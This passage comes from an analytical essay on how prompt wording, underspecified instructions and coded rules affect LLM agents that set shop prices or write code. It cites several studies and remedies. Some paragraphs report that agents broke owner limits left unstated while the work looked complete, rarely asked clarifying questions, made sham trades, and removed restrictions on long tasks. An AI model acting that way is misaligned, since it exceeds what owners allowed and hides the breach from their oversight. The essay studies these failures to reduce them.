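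The conclusion also depends on how often managers write harmful instructions. Switching from the neutral to the volume-biased instruction cost that agent $1.44 million. If managers wrote such an instruction in one year out of 20, the average cost would be about $72,000 a year, and two runs of the same system can easily differ by more than that (roughly $100,000). If they wrote one every other year, it would be about $720,000 a year, more than half of the agent's profit under the neutral instruction.

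The third premise is true, but a tester can learn a lot from a sample. If 5% of the wordings in use caused a failure, the chance that 59 randomly chosen ones all passed would be 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%. If all 59 pass, that is therefore good evidence that fewer than 5% of wordings cause failures. Choosing them at random is difficult, because the wordings a developer invents for a test may not resemble the ones managers will later write.

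### How small differences grow over a year

Dependence on wording is more serious in long tasks, because each decision starts from the result of the last one. Suppose the shop starts with a price of $100, and one wording nudges the price up by 2% every week while another nudges it down by 2%. After 52 weeks, the prices are

100 × 1.02⁵² ≈ $280 and 100 × 0.98⁵² ≈ $35.

The second price falls below the $50 unit cost in week 35, but no single week's change would alarm a manager.

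This is the worst case, since every nudge goes the same way. If each nudge were up or down at random, the price would end within about 15% of its starting level in roughly two years out of three. The slight rewording discussed earlier raised the chance of one action in a tied decision from 50% to 55%. The same shift toward upward nudges would raise the final price by about 11%.

Feedback also limits the drift. If the agent each week closed a tenth of the gap between its price and a good price, a constant 2% upward nudge would leave the price about 20% too high instead of 180%. But an agent may ignore the feedback, as the LLM-only agent did when it kept discounting at a loss.

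Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) show that a single decision can reveal little about the long run in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. They wrote simple programs to imitate a language-model pricing agent. Two of these programs predicted the agent's next decision equally well, with an average error of 4.9% of the price range. When each program set prices in the agent's place for 2,000 periods, one ended up about 8% of the price range away from the agent's own final prices, and the other about 28%.

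### What a short prompt leaves out

The instruction "Maximize profit through aggressive volume expansion" doesn't cover whether the shop may sell below cost, how large a loss is acceptable or whether customers' trust matters. The model has to fill these gaps, and the prompt's wording can influence how it does so.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call a prompt underspecified when it omits something essential, so that several conflicting behaviors would all satisfy it. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each test prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for one job, and the researchers checked whether the output also met the other 10.

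In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on formatting, at 70.7%, and worst on requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning travelers about the weather, at 22.9%. A rule against selling below cost unless the owner has approved a loss is also conditional, so a model may not follow it reliably unless the prompt states it.

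Success on unstated requirements also varied more from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, more than twice that for stated requirements. The prompts differed in which other requirements they listed, so text about one requirement was affecting behavior on another. A phrase about volume could similarly affect whether an agent keeps to an unstated price floor, although the experiment didn't include biased phrases.

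*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 computer tasks with full instructions, and then with some of the information vague or missing. The tests covered five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four agent programs, for 20,160 runs in all.

| Instructions | Finished the task | Finished it within the owner's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 25.0% |
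| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Background vague | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Background missing | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Limits vague | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 0.0% |

When the instructions left out the owner's limits, agents finished as many tasks as they did with full instructions but always broke a rule the owner had in mind. This is partly due to the test's design, which includes tools that the unstated rules forbid. The result should still worry an owner, because the work looks complete and nothing prompts anyone to check it.

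Agents rarely asked about what was missing. In three of the four agent programs, they asked a question in 9% to 11% of the runs with incomplete instructions, and in the fourth, 27%. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering those questions would raise success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the limits were missing. A missing goal is easier for an agent to notice than missing limits, because the agent can carry on without stated limits.

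*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes three ways agents respond to an incomplete request. They ask a question, state an assumption and go ahead, or show no sign of noticing that anything is missing. The first two let the owner catch a wrong guess. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents ask more when they don't know which item the user means, but not when the user's intention is vague, because vagueness gives them nothing specific to ask about. A preference for volume is vague in this sense, so a pricing agent may well act on it without asking. *LHAW* (2026) found that some agents cut corners or removed restrictions on long tasks with missing information.

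### Is a bad prompt just a bad specification?

One objection is that a prompt is a specification, and every system fails when someone specifies the wrong thing. An ordinary pricing program would also lose money if someone entered the wrong unit cost, and nobody would call it fragile. Some AM-Bench failures are like this, since no agent can reliably deliver a result that nobody described.

The objection holds when a prompt omits facts or replaces the goal. It is weaker for the volume-biased instruction, which still gave profit as the aim. Someone who enters the wrong cost into an ordinary program can calculate the effect, but a manager can't tell from reading two similar sentences that one will lead the agent to earn over a million dollars and the other to lose $99,000. The difficulty of foreseeing the damage from such a small change is more worrying than the damage itself.

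The owner also can't easily solve the problem by writing every requirement into the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that models followed 98.7% of requirements when given one at a time. When a prompt contained 19, the figure fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. Some of the requirements conflicted, but models also neglected others that had no obvious conflict. Both models date from 2024, so the drop is probably smaller for current ones.

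### Can an owner freeze the prompt and test it like code?

An owner can test a prompt before using it, just as software teams test a change before releasing it. In a shop like Akarlar's, one instruction stays in place all year, so the owner could test it for a few hours and then stop anyone from editing it. That largely answers the second premise for the instruction itself.

The rest of the prompt keeps changing, though. Sales figures and tool results arrive every week, and an agent that talks to customers reads new phrasing in every conversation. Freezing the instruction also takes more discipline than many teams have. Yang and colleagues, citing earlier studies of software projects, say that prompts change often and with little version control.

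A prompt's results can also change when the model is updated. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 using the same prompts. Most updates left results stable or improved them, but 22.9% of comparisons showed a decline. The success rate fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated requirements. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write text that readers could skim.

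An owner can avoid silent updates by running a downloadable model, or can repeat the tests whenever the provider changes the model. Either way, the tests have to cover requirements that the prompt doesn't state, since performance on those is most likely to get worse.

### Are better prompts also steadier?

If the highest-scoring prompts are also the ones whose scores change least when someone rephrases them, ordinary prompt engineering would reduce fragility as a side effect. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) report such a pattern in a paper that is also called *Beyond Prompt Engineering* but is unrelated to Akarlar's.

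They took 12,000 instructions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one ten times: two paraphrases, two versions with irrelevant background, two in a different style, two with vaguer language and two with typos. Qwen-Plus answered all 132,000 prompts, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. For each instruction, the researchers compared the average score of its 11 versions with their standard deviation. The fitted line was

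average score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation,

and it accounted for 70% of the variation in average scores. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law and advise developers to choose prompts with high, steady scores.

Each point on the graph is a different task, so the pattern doesn't show that improving a prompt makes it steadier. An easy task gets high scores whatever the wording, so its average is high and its spread is small. A single low score, whatever caused it, also lowers the average and raises the standard deviation. If all 11 versions score 90, the average is 90 and the standard deviation is 0. If one version drops to 30, the average falls to about 85 and the standard deviation rises to 17.

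A second experiment is more useful because it changed the prompts but kept the same kinds of task. A program added technical terms and explicit directions to 2,000 prompts of each kind.

| Task | Average score, original | Average score, revised | Standard deviation, original | Standard deviation, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |
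| Math | 75.7 | 78.5 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 | 84.7 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| Health | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |

The revised prompts gave steadier scores on every task, but lower scores in creative writing and health. With the original prompts, scores also depended on the task. Health had the highest average and the smallest spread, while logic puzzles had the lowest average and the largest spread.

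Some of the added consistency came from narrowing the request. In one example, the program changed a request to sort a list into a request to use QuickSort, a particular sorting method, which reduces variation by making a decision the user had left open. A shop owner could likewise make the agent more consistent by adding "keep the price between $100 and $130", but this helps only if the owner already knows that the range is good. The experiment also tested single answers, not agents, and relied on one AI judge.

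### Wording is one setting among several

Focusing only on wording may be misleading, because other settings can change an agent's behavior just as much. Bichler and colleagues tested this in the two-firm market that Fish and colleagues had used, with Gemini 3 Flash setting both firms' prices. They measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the level that maximizes the firms' combined profit.

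In the starting setup, each agent saw the full recent price history, including its rival's prices, and chose one price per period. Prices ended near 1 on the index. Asking agents to pick from a fixed list of prices, or to give probabilities over that list, made no real difference. Hiding the rival's prices or replacing the history with a summary roughly halved the index. A version that combined probabilities, summaries, hidden rival prices and less frequent decisions lowered it to 0.13. Each setup had only five runs, which varied widely, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

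The agents' notes may explain why the information mattered. In a related comparison, at least 96% of the notes discussed the rival when the agents saw its prices and the full history, compared with at most 6% when the agents had only summaries and couldn't see the rival's prices. An agent that doesn't take its rival into account is less likely to keep its price high to avoid a price war.

The agent's performance also depends on its opponent. In single illustrative runs in a simpler market, the same kind of agent earned 63% of the two firms' combined profit against one learning program and 46% against another. Bichler and colleagues conclude that anyone auditing a pricing agent has to examine the whole deployed system, not only its prompt.

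This weakens the argument from wording in one respect. If every agent depends on many settings, dependence on one of them doesn't separate fragile agents from sound ones. But any manager can rewrite a sentence in the prompt, while only a developer is likely to change a setting such as how the software summarizes past sales, and a developer can be expected to test the result.

### How much does prompt engineering buy?

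Prompt engineering helped very little in at least one demanding test. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 50 feature requests from a large commercial iPhone app, and compared 12 prompts on one agent, Claude Code running the model GLM 4.6. The baseline prompt addressed the agent as an iOS developer and asked it to read the requirements carefully and make the changes. The "defensive programming" prompt also asked for code that could handle problems such as missing data, slow networks and low memory.

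| Prompts | Tasks solved | Individual checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 5 of 50 | 19.3% |
| Defensive programming, quality focused, example driven, chain of thought | 5 of 50 | 21.8% to 26.7% |
| Explicit instructions, emphasis on the visual design | 4 of 50 | 17.8% to 18.0% |
| Test driven | 3 of 50 | 22.0% |
| Detailed role, structured checklist, context rich, comprehensive | 2 of 50 | 20.7% to 22.7% |

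The evidence that wording changed the number of solved tasks is weak. The agent solved no more tasks with any of the 11 other prompts than with the baseline, and it solved fewer with seven, but the best and worst prompts differed by only three tasks. Tian and colleagues didn't repeat these runs, but they did repeat two other setups. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 solved three, four and three tasks, and Codex with the same model solved two every time. If the 12 prompts were equally good and results varied as much as in the repeated Claude Code runs, the best and worst would still typically differ by about two tasks.

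The four prompts at the bottom of the table are all long or elaborate, so there may be a real effect there. That would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that models struggle with many requirements at once. But the detailed-role and checklist prompts have identical results on both measures, and so do the context-rich and comprehensive prompts. These matches may be a coincidence or a reporting error.

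The strongest evidence for the defensive prompt is that its code passed about 120 of the 449 individual checks, compared with 87 for the baseline. This 7.4-point gain is over the plain baseline, not over complex prompts as the paper's summary states. Checks on the same task aren't independent, so the gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The checks also inspected the code's text without running the app, so extra code might have passed more of them without working any better.

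Automatic prompt improvement brought modest gains in another study, by Yang and colleagues. Standard tools raised accuracy by an average of 2.8% on two of the three tasks and lowered it by 1.1% on the third. Tools that checked each requirement separately raised accuracy by 4.8% on average.

The coding agent solved few tasks overall, and it solved about as many with a plain request as with any crafted one. So it didn't rely on prompt engineering in the sense of the first premise.

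### What to infer from dependence on wording

If rephrasing an instruction cuts an agent's profit in half, its score under one prompt is a poor estimate of its score under another. Comparisons between agents are unreliable for the same reason. In AM-Bench, the two GPT models had the highest success rates with full instructions but came fourth and fifth out of five when the instructions were incomplete. An owner who chose a model by its results on a well-written prompt might choose the wrong model for a workplace where people write prompts carelessly.

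A model that fails under one wording may still have the necessary skill, since it may succeed under another. Success under a crafted prompt can come partly from advice in the prompt, so it doesn't prove that the model has the skill. In the margin-biased year, good advice in the prompt accounted for part of the LLM-only agent's profit, but the same advice could reduce profit in a market where customers care more about price.

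Dependence on wording also doesn't show that extra components will help. In AM-Bench, switching from one agent program to another raised one model's success rate by 8.6 percentage points and lowered another's by 8.1.

Sometimes a better sentence in the prompt is enough. In CoffeeBench, one added line stopped the sham trades. Akarlar never tested whether a better sentence could have fixed the LLM-only agent. Even when a new sentence works, the agent's owner needs to repeat the test after the next edit or model update.

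## What makes an agent depend less on its wording?

Fixed rules enforced in code are the best-supported protection against a biased instruction, but they only limit the damage. Choosing prompts for stability or training a model on many wordings can make the model less sensitive to harmless rewording. Nobody appears to have tested whether either method helps when an instruction favors volume or margin.

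| Remedy | Where it acts | Tested on rewordings? | Tested on biased instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint checker | Outside the model | No | Yes, in single runs |
| Consequence predictor | Outside the model | No | Yes, but with a different prompt |
| Value of trust set in code | Outside the model | No | No |
| Full goal and priorities stated | In the prompt | No | Only for sham trades |
| Prompt chosen for stability | In the prompt | Yes | No |
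| Calibrating or averaging answers | On the model's output | Formatting only | No |
| Training on many wordings | In the model | Yes | No |
| Consistency training | In the model | Yes | No |

### Rules enforced in code

A constraint checker works under any instruction because its only input is the proposed action. This makes the worst case easy to estimate. On the demand curve used earlier, with trust held fixed, a shop that always charged Akarlar's $59 minimum would make about $13,600 a week before overhead and advertising. If it also spent the $5,000 advertising maximum and gained no sales, it would still keep about $5,600 a week after those costs, or $291,000 a year.

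As the experiment showed, the checker doesn't help the agent choose a good price within the permitted range. It also depends on the facts in its code being up to date. If a supplier raised the unit cost to $70 and nobody updated the rule, the floor would stay at $59. The shop could then lose $11 on every sale without the checker recording a violation.

In *Harness as an Asset*, Zhang (2026) acknowledges this weakness in a second system built around coded rules, the Convergent AI Agent Framework (CAAF). If someone writes a flawed rule, CAAF will reliably produce designs that satisfy it. Zhang therefore recommends testing the rules on examples already known to be acceptable or unacceptable. For the shop, one such example would be a price just below the current unit cost.

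CAAF is meant for engineering design and works as follows:

1. A language model divides the problem into parts. A separate model call handles each part and sees only the information it needs.
2. Program code tests the proposed values against the rules and reports the size of any violation.
3. A reviewing model turns that report into a correction. Values that have passed become read-only, so fixing one violation can't undo earlier progress.
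4. If no values can satisfy every rule, the system stops and offers a person a list of rules to relax, with the cost of each choice.

In the main test, a self-driving car is traveling at 120 km/h when heavy rain cuts its view to 30 meters. The system has to choose what speed the car should reach in five seconds. To stop within the visible distance, the car must slow to 55 km/h or less. To avoid being hit from behind, it must stay at 84 km/h or above. No speed satisfies both rules, so the correct answer is to report the conflict.

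Zhang ran each system 30 times with and without a hint to check for a contradiction.

| System | Conflict reported, no hint | Conflict reported, with hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0% | 50% |
| CAAF with GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% |

The hint adds the information that "no solution" is an acceptable answer, so it changes more than the wording. CAAF already has that option built into its code. The test shows that the software made the hint unnecessary, but not that CAAF would be unaffected by other changes in wording.

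In another test, which came closer to a biased instruction, Zhang added irrelevant details and a business requirement to brake gently so that a VIP passenger could sleep. GPT-4o's average speed rose from 57.9 to 63.7 km/h. CAAF reported the conflict in all 20 runs both with and without the additions. GPT-4o missed it every time even without the additions, so the test couldn't show whether they made its detection worse.

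A system that always reported a conflict would also get perfect scores on these tests. To rule that out, Zhang increased the visible distance to 90 meters, which makes any speed from 84 to 95 km/h acceptable. CAAF chose a valid speed in all 20 runs, although this version used GPT-4o to propose the speeds.

A checker's value can also depend on how well the model responds to a rejection. In a harder task, the model had to design a chemical reactor under seven rules, three of which conflict. Claude Haiku 4.5, with access to the checking code but not the rest of CAAF, failed in all 20 runs because it repeatedly introduced one violation while fixing another. Claude Opus 4 with extended reasoning succeeded in all 20 runs with the same access, as did Haiku inside the full system. Akarlar's checker avoids this problem by correcting the price itself.

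### Predicting consequences and putting a price on trust

A consequence predictor can help with the choice that a checker leaves open, but its forecasts can be wrong if its data no longer match the market. Suppose it learned from Akarlar's market, where a 1% price rise cuts sales by about 1.2%. Then a new rival arrives, and the same rise cuts sales by 2.5%. If the shop still sells 800 units at $100, the best price for a single week is now about $83, which makes $42,100 before overhead and advertising. An agent following the old forecasts might stay at $150 and make only $29,000.

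A low confidence score is meant to make the agent more cautious, but the scores come from how well the predictor fits its training data, so they could stay high after the market changes. Retraining every ten weeks might not help much either, because ten weeks at the wrong price would cost about $130,000 in this example, and ten new observations might do little to change a model trained on 25,000 old ones.

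A cross-scenario test wouldn't reveal this error. If the agent charged $150 under every instruction because it trusted the same outdated forecast, its results would be consistent.

A simpler approach is to set part of the goal as a number in code, as with Akarlar's trust multiplier. The owner then has to decide how much profit to give up for trust, and rewriting the prompt doesn't change the number.

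The evidence that this setting controls the agent is weak. Akarlar reports that the five runs with different multipliers lie close to the best available tradeoffs between profit and trust, but the lowest multiplier beat the next three on both profit and trust. Those runs used only the neutral instruction, so they don't show whether a fixed value of trust protects against a biased instruction.

### Stating the whole goal in the prompt

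A prompt can sometimes provide much of the benefit of a checker. In the reactor task, GPT-4o-mini never reported the conflict under the basic prompt. When Zhang added the rules' formulas to the prompt and told the model to apply them itself and retry up to three times, it found the conflict in 19 of 20 runs, without any code checking its answers.

This is evidence against Akarlar's argument that no prompt can make a language model check constraints reliably enough. One failure in 20 would still be too many for a dangerous chemical process, where code is clearly the better choice. It might be acceptable for setting a shop's weekly price, especially if a manager reviewed unusual prices.

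Zhang argues that hints become less reliable as problems get more complex. But with a hint, GPT-4o-mini did better on the seven-rule reactor problem (70%) than on the two-rule driving problem (50%). With 20 or 30 runs each, that difference could be chance.

For the shop, a fuller prompt could put the owner's aims in order:

1. Never charge less than $59.
2. Keep trust at or above 0.65.
3. Within those limits, maximize the year's profit.
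4. Choose the lowest price that keeps weekly profit within 5% of the best available.

The last line limits how much profit the agent can give up for volume, which "aggressive volume expansion" does not. If $125 were the best price that kept trust high enough, the agent could lower its price to about $114. On the demand curve used earlier, it would then sell 12% more units and make just under 5% less profit before overhead and advertising.

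Nobody appears to have tested a prompt like this on a pricing agent, but two earlier results suggest it could help. In CoffeeBench, one added sentence stopped the sham trades, and Xie and colleagues found that explicit directions were associated with steadier scores. However, models follow each requirement less reliably as a prompt gets longer, so a short list of priorities is probably safer than a long list of warnings. A later editor can also remove the benefit by deleting the sentence that produces it.

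### Choosing prompts for stability

Developers usually choose the prompt with the highest average score. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) also counted how often rephrasing a prompt changed the model's answer. The model read medical records, for instance to identify which type of multiple sclerosis a note described.

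Their program improves a prompt in a loop:

1. It runs the current prompt on a set of examples and measures accuracy.
2. A language model writes three paraphrases of the prompt. The program measures the flip rate, which is the share of answers that change under a paraphrase.
3. It collects wrong and unstable answers, and a language model uses them to propose new prompts.
4. It scores each proposal and keeps the best one if it beats the current prompt.

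With equal weights, the score is

J = 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × flip rate.

The researchers compared this with a search that used accuracy alone. The table averages the published results over three tasks.

| Model | Flip rate, accuracy only | Flip rate, both | Accuracy, accuracy only | Accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0% | 4.9% | 78.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 25.3% | 13.4% | 66.9% | 59.3% |
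| GPT-OSS-20B | 29.1% | 22.0% | 70.2% | 68.7% |

The flip rate fell in eight of the nine combinations of task and model. On average it dropped by 7.4 percentage points, while accuracy dropped by 3.7.

The largest improvement is also the least convincing. When Llama-4 Maverick judged whether a medical record could support a request, its flip rate fell from 30.9% to 3.6%, but its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 52.7%, which is barely better than guessing on a yes-or-no task. A prompt that made the model always answer "yes" would have a flip rate of zero. The chosen prompt still scores clearly higher on the formula, at 0.246 compared with 0.162.

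A shop owner using this method should therefore set a minimum profit first and compare stability only among prompts that reach it.

The study also compared many prompts for the same task and model, and found that prompts with similar accuracy could have very different flip rates. A high average score therefore doesn't guarantee stability. The evidence is limited because each search used only 50 examples, and the reported results appear to come from the same examples that guided the search. A language model also wrote all the paraphrases, and none favored one aim over another.

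### Calibrating or averaging the answers

Software can also correct for a prompt's format after the model has produced its answer probabilities. The idea behind batch calibration is to subtract the average probability that each format gives an answer. Suppose the shop agent can raise, keep or cut its price. Over many weeks, one prompt format gives "cut" an average probability of 60%, and another gives it 40%. This week the formats give it 65% and 45%. Subtracting the averages leaves five percentage points in both cases, so the effect of the format disappears.

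In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared it with other methods on eight open models and 52 tasks. They changed only formatting, such as capitals, spacing and punctuation, and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy over ten formats.

| Method | Models with a clearly smaller gap | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | 6 of 8 | Works poorly when one answer is usually right |
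| Averaging probabilities over several formats | 4 of 8 | One bad format can lower accuracy |
| Training on varied formats | 1 of 8 | Needs training data |

Batch calibration also raised average accuracy on all eight models. But it assumes that each answer should occur about equally often. When the researchers made one answer correct 90% of the time, its performance fell more than that of any other method. A pricing agent could easily face this problem, because in a stable market the right move in most weeks is to keep the price.

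Averaging across wordings suits an agent better. The software could give the agent several wordings of the same instruction each week and use the median of the proposed prices, so that one odd wording had little influence. The agent would have to run once for each wording, and the method wouldn't help if every wording were biased toward volume.

All these methods were tested under easier conditions than an agent faces, because the software could pick the most probable answer from a fixed list. When a model had to write its answer instead, its accuracy always varied more with the format. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 percentage points for written answers and 1.5 for picked ones. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, which required an exact match.

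### Training a model on many wordings

Training can reduce dependence on wording without any extra work when the agent runs. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, compares several ways to do this.

The training data covered 48 datasets with 417,238 examples, and the final test used 11 datasets with different kinds of tasks. Each dataset had 4 to 15 prompt templates written by people before Sadrieh removed those that were broken or changed the task. The models were two versions each of Llama and Qwen3, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

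Training adjusts a model's parameters to make the correct answer more likely. Sadrieh found that different wordings of the same example often push a parameter in opposite directions. In the smallest Llama model, this happened with at least two wordings for 57% of the parameters. Averaging the adjustments reduced their size by about a fifth.

Sadrieh's main method, Prompt-TIES, reduces this cancellation in four steps:

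1. Calculate the adjustment for each wording separately.
2. For each wording, discard the smallest 20% of the adjustments.
3. For each parameter, find the direction with the larger total.
4. Average only the adjustments in that direction.

For example, suppose three wordings produce changes of +0.6, +0.5 and −0.8 to one parameter. Their ordinary average is +0.1. The positive changes have the larger total, so Prompt-TIES ignores the −0.8 and applies +0.55, the average of the other two. A variant called Prompt-DARE discards 20% of the changes at random and scales up the rest.

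On the two small models, both methods roughly halved how much a typical question's score varied with the wording. Accuracy fell somewhat on the small Llama model, but on the small Qwen model they were also the most accurate methods. The advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh had trained with LoRA, a technique that adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Sadrieh suspects that the merging method doesn't suit LoRA.

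Model size mattered more than the training method. Even the best method left the small models with at least twice as much variation as the best large ones.

Simply shuffling all the wordings together gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models. Adding more wordings also helped, though each addition helped less. Looking for one ideal wording was less useful, because the two small models shared the same best template on only about 30% of the datasets.

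After every kind of training, the difference between the best and worst templates was still 34% to 57% of average performance. Scoring may account for part of this gap, since the main score measured how closely the model's text matched the expected answer. The gap narrowed on all four models when Sadrieh only checked which of the listed answers the model gave the highest probability.

Training on many wordings may not always be necessary. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) used a single template to train 12 models to produce random values from a specified distribution. After training, all 12 varied less under rewording. The household agents that Kim and colleagues tested had also trained on fixed phrasing, but they often failed when an object had a different name. The results may differ because the rewordings in the random-value test left the distribution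 and its parameters unchanged.

### Training for consistency directly

Consistency training adds an explicit penalty for answering differently when the wording changes. One version, PPCL, minimizes

loss = error on the correct answers + λ × divergence between wordings,

where the divergence compares the model's answer probabilities under different wordings, and λ sets how much it counts. Another version, CoIN, trains the model to represent different wordings of one example similarly and different examples differently.

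Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) found in *Prompt-Robust Language Models* that neither PPCL nor CoIN reliably beat ordinary training on varied wordings. There were exceptions, such as the larger Qwen model, on which CoIN had the best average score. On the Llama models, PPCL produced the most consistent answers for familiar tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new ones. CoIN separated examples well when the model's input included the correct answer, but hardly at all when it contained only the prompt, as it would in use.

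Ordinary training helped most with the worst wordings. Using one template per batch raised the small Llama model's worst-template score from 0.210 to 0.363. The paper recommends this schedule because it improves results on the worst wording, while the thesis favors full shuffling for its accuracy, so the best schedule is still unsettled.

### When a model ignores wording that matters

A model can become more consistent by getting the same question wrong every time. Sadrieh examined six difficult questions about cause and effect. After Prompt-TIES training, the small Llama model gave the same answer under every wording for four of them, but it answered one of the six wrong under every wording. The thesis's main measure of variation leaves out questions that a model never gets right, so a question that goes from sometimes right to always wrong no longer adds to the model's measured variation.

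An agent could also learn to ignore a change of goal. PPCL's consistency penalty is zero whenever the answers match, even if the prompts ask for different things. In Sadrieh's tests, training on correct answers discouraged this. A pricing agent has no known correct price to learn from, so carelessly chosen training pairs could do more harm. If the developer labeled "maximize profit" and "revenue is the only metric this year" as equivalent, training would teach the agent to treat them alike.

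The developer would catch this by running a directional test before and after training. Suppose the agent charges $125 under the neutral instruction and responds to other instructions as follows.

| Change to the instruction | Price change before training | Price change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewording | $12 up or down | $2 up or down |
| Revenue becomes the only goal | $40 down | $6 down |

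The agent has become less responsive to its instructions in general, without learning which differences matter. Its response to the new goal has shrunk by 85%, almost exactly as much as its response to rewording. On the demand curve used earlier, a $40 price cut would raise weekly revenue by about 8%, and a $6 cut by only 1%. A test made up only of rewordings would miss this loss and show a large improvement.

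The test should therefore require a minimum price change as well as the right direction, since even a $6 cut moves the price the right way. It should include changes that call for higher prices, such as a rise in unit cost, because otherwise an agent that cut its price after any edit would pass. The developer should keep some of the goal changes out of training so that the agent can't pass by memorizing them.

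Coded rules can also block legitimate requests. If the owner wants to clear old stock at $45, a $59 floor will stop the agent however clearly the owner asks. In Zhang's system, a person can approve the smallest rule change that would allow the request. A shop could do the same by lowering the floor to $45 only for the old stock, until it sells out.
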